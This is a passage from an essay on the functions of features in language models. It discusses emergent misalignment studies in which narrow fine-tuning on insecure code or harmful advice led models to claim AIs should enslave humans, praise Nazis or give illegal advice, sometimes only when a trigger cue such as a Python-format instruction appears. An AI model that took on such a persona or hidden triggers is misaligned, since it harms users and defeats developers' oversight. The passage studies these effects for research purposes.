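To apply the theory to a language model, we ask what later training did with each feature it inherited. Grammar probably kept a function throughout, first because it improved the base model's predictions and then also because people rank garbled answers badly during fine-tuning. But if the fine-tuning examples never called for the voice of a swindler, there was little selection pressure to strengthen or remove the model's ability to write in it. That ability could survive after losing its function, like the remains of the cave fish's eyes.

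The comparison with fish is imperfect. In fish, harmful mutations gradually spoil a trait that selection has stopped maintaining, so a biologist who finds a complex trait still working can infer that selection has probably been maintaining it. A model's weights mostly stay the same until an update changes them, so an ability's survival through fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning selected for it. Developers can also penalize a model for drifting too far from its earlier outputs, as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT. This penalty maintains old features because they help reproduce the earlier model's outputs, whether or not those outputs were useful.

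A frozen model in long use is a harder case. We could handle it by measuring recency in opportunities for selection instead of calendar time. If "recent" meant the last few months or years, a model that nobody retrained would eventually lose all its functions, although nothing about it had changed. A chatbot's false answer would then count as a malfunction in its first year but not in its tenth. This seems wrong, and the theory does not require it. A fish's eyes can lose their function over many generations in which selection could have maintained them but didn't. A frozen network has no such opportunities for selection, so its last updates remain its recent history, however long ago they happened.

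People may also continue to select among whole models after their weights are frozen. For example, a company may keep running a model its customers like and retire one they don't. This could maintain the function of giving customers satisfactory answers, but it would do little to maintain the functions of individual features, because the company keeps or retires all the weights together.

### Training on insecure code

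Researchers can study what a further stage of training does by adding one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response. The requests did not mention security, and the responses consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

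The researchers then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful the answers were, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, harmful or illegal advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

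They compared these models with three others. The first was trained on secure code, and the second on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests. None of the three showed similar misbehaviour on the open questions, so the researchers suggested that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

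Fine-tuning on other narrow material has the same effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. They also cite work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%.

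### Selected behaviour and its by-products

The fine-tuning data contained no questions about ruling the world. It also gave the model no occasion to praise Nazis, so a tendency to do so could not have made any training example more predictable. The fine-tuning therefore selected only for writing insecure code, and the broad misbehaviour was a side effect of whatever the training changed to achieve this.

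*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and is shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added them to a model that had received no such fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions cause the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues cite similar work, which found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature that then becomes active on unrelated questions.

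Sober's distinction fits this case quite well. Training selected *for* insecure code, and there was selection *of* a malicious persona because strengthening it was a way to make insecure code more probable. If that is right, the strengthened persona has the function of producing insecure code, and its effect on other conversations is a by-product. Unlike the thump of a heart, this by-product did not occur during selection, but was a disposition that nobody saw until someone asked the model a different kind of question.

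Fine-tuning on insecure code made the model misbehave broadly, rather than write insecure code and remain otherwise pleasant. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing that the broad change is the easier solution for the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the broad solution is also more stable than the narrow one and fits the training examples better. These are facts about the learner, like the maze agents' preference for shape over colour. Someone who knew only that the fine-tuning selected for insecure code could not have predicted the broader misbehaviour.

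Fine-tuning does not seem to have created the persona, so the persona's original function probably comes from an earlier stage. Novels and internet forums contain many malicious characters, and features that represent such characters would have helped a base model predict what they say next. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the effect does not depend on the later training that makes models into safe assistants. On a simple historical view, the persona's function is still to predict what malicious characters say, and producing insecure code is an additional function. On the recent-history theory, the older function may have lapsed during the fine-tuning that made GPT-4o an assistant, in which case producing insecure code is the persona's only current function.

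Alternatively, fine-tuning on insecure code may only have weakened the restraint that safety training had added, without creating or strengthening any tendency to misbehave. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) expresses this view in its subtitle, which describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment. The misbehaviour would then come entirely from pre-training, and fine-tuning would only have uncovered it.

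Some of Betley and colleagues' results are hard to explain as the erosion of safety training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests lost some restraint but did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help. Base models had no safety training to lose, yet those trained on insecure code became much more misaligned than those trained on secure code. Erosion may still be part of the explanation, since Betley and colleagues cite evidence that models without safety training become more misaligned than models with it.

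### Cues from an earlier stage

Developers who found such a problem would probably try to train it away. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) tested several ways to do this on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. The methods usually worked on the standard questions, but the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

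In one experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight open questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Plain questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
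| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The share of insecure code examples needed to produce emergent misalignment seems to be much lower than the 75% minimum that earlier work suggested, if researchers look for the effect in the right place.

The cue need not involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o responded normally to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its responses to someone who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

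Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and on helpful conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python instruction, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned overall, but most of those came from two of the eight questions. Some effect of the insecure-code training therefore remained, much as the maze agents kept some of their first-stage values.

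The recent-history theory sensibly describes what survived. The helpful conversations did not maintain the persona for writing insecure code, so that function was presumably lapsing. But they contained few prompts that looked like the code requests, so they had little effect on how the model responds to such prompts. The function can lapse well before the disposition does, and the theory doesn't predict how long the disposition will last.

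Dubiński and colleagues repeated the earlier training on requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, with GPT-4.1, and again found almost no misalignment on the plain questions. But when they added a cue by presenting the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The cue had almost no effect on GPT-4o. A legitimate reason for the code may therefore limit where the misbehaviour appears without always preventing it.

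Developers have trained frontier models with a similar technique, inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This reduced its misbehaviour on plain questions, but telling it to be direct and honest brought some of the misbehaviour back. The same instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Training on responses the model itself had written, or including written reasoning in the data, generally reduced the problem but did not reliably remove it.

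Other findings suggest that the effect may not be robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost immediately, largely because the responses differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

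The standard questions can also miss changes in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 models, made by fine-tuning 8 models on each of 13 datasets. One model trained on insecure code and another on a mathematics dataset both scored zero on the eight questions, yet the first had become more prone to discrimination and the second to deception. The questions are still informative, because scores across all 104 models correlated strongly (0.84) with a broader measure of behavioural change.

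The models named in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may respond differently. Newer models are not necessarily less susceptible, since Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Whether this is goal misgeneralization

At first sight, emergent misalignment resembles the CoinRun failure. The insecure code in the training data was consistent with both a narrow aim, writing flawed code, and a broad one, doing harm. Questions about boredom or marriage distinguish between these aims, and the model sometimes answers them as though it had the broad one.

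Betley and colleagues nevertheless consider it a different phenomenon from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at any goal. Their results mostly support this. Shah and colleagues' definition requires behaviour that is consistent with some other goal, and a model whose goal was to do harm would presumably not give acceptable answers to 80% of the questions or refuse explicit requests for harmful help. The behaviour looks more like that of an unstable character than of an agent with a plan. Butlin's theory also supports the distinction, because it implies that fine-tuning the model to predict example responses could change the functions of its features but not give it a new goal.

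There is still a gap between function and disposition, but only if the model's function comes from an earlier stage of training. If its function is to write insecure code, it performs that function well, and the open questions are irrelevant to it. If OpenAI's earlier training gave GPT-4o the function of producing helpful and harmless answers, and the model still has that function, then advice to commit a crime is a failure to perform it. The recent-history theory probably allows this, since 6,000 examples are a small part of the model's training. But with enough further training on harmful data, the model would lose the old function, and the same advice would no longer count as a failure.

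The gap in GPT-4o has a different cause from the one in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent's weights stayed the same while its levels changed. GPT-4o received the same plain questions before and after training on insecure code, and its answers changed because its weights had changed. Judged by the function that its earlier training gave it, the model is defective, and its failure on those questions is a malfunction rather than a mismatch.
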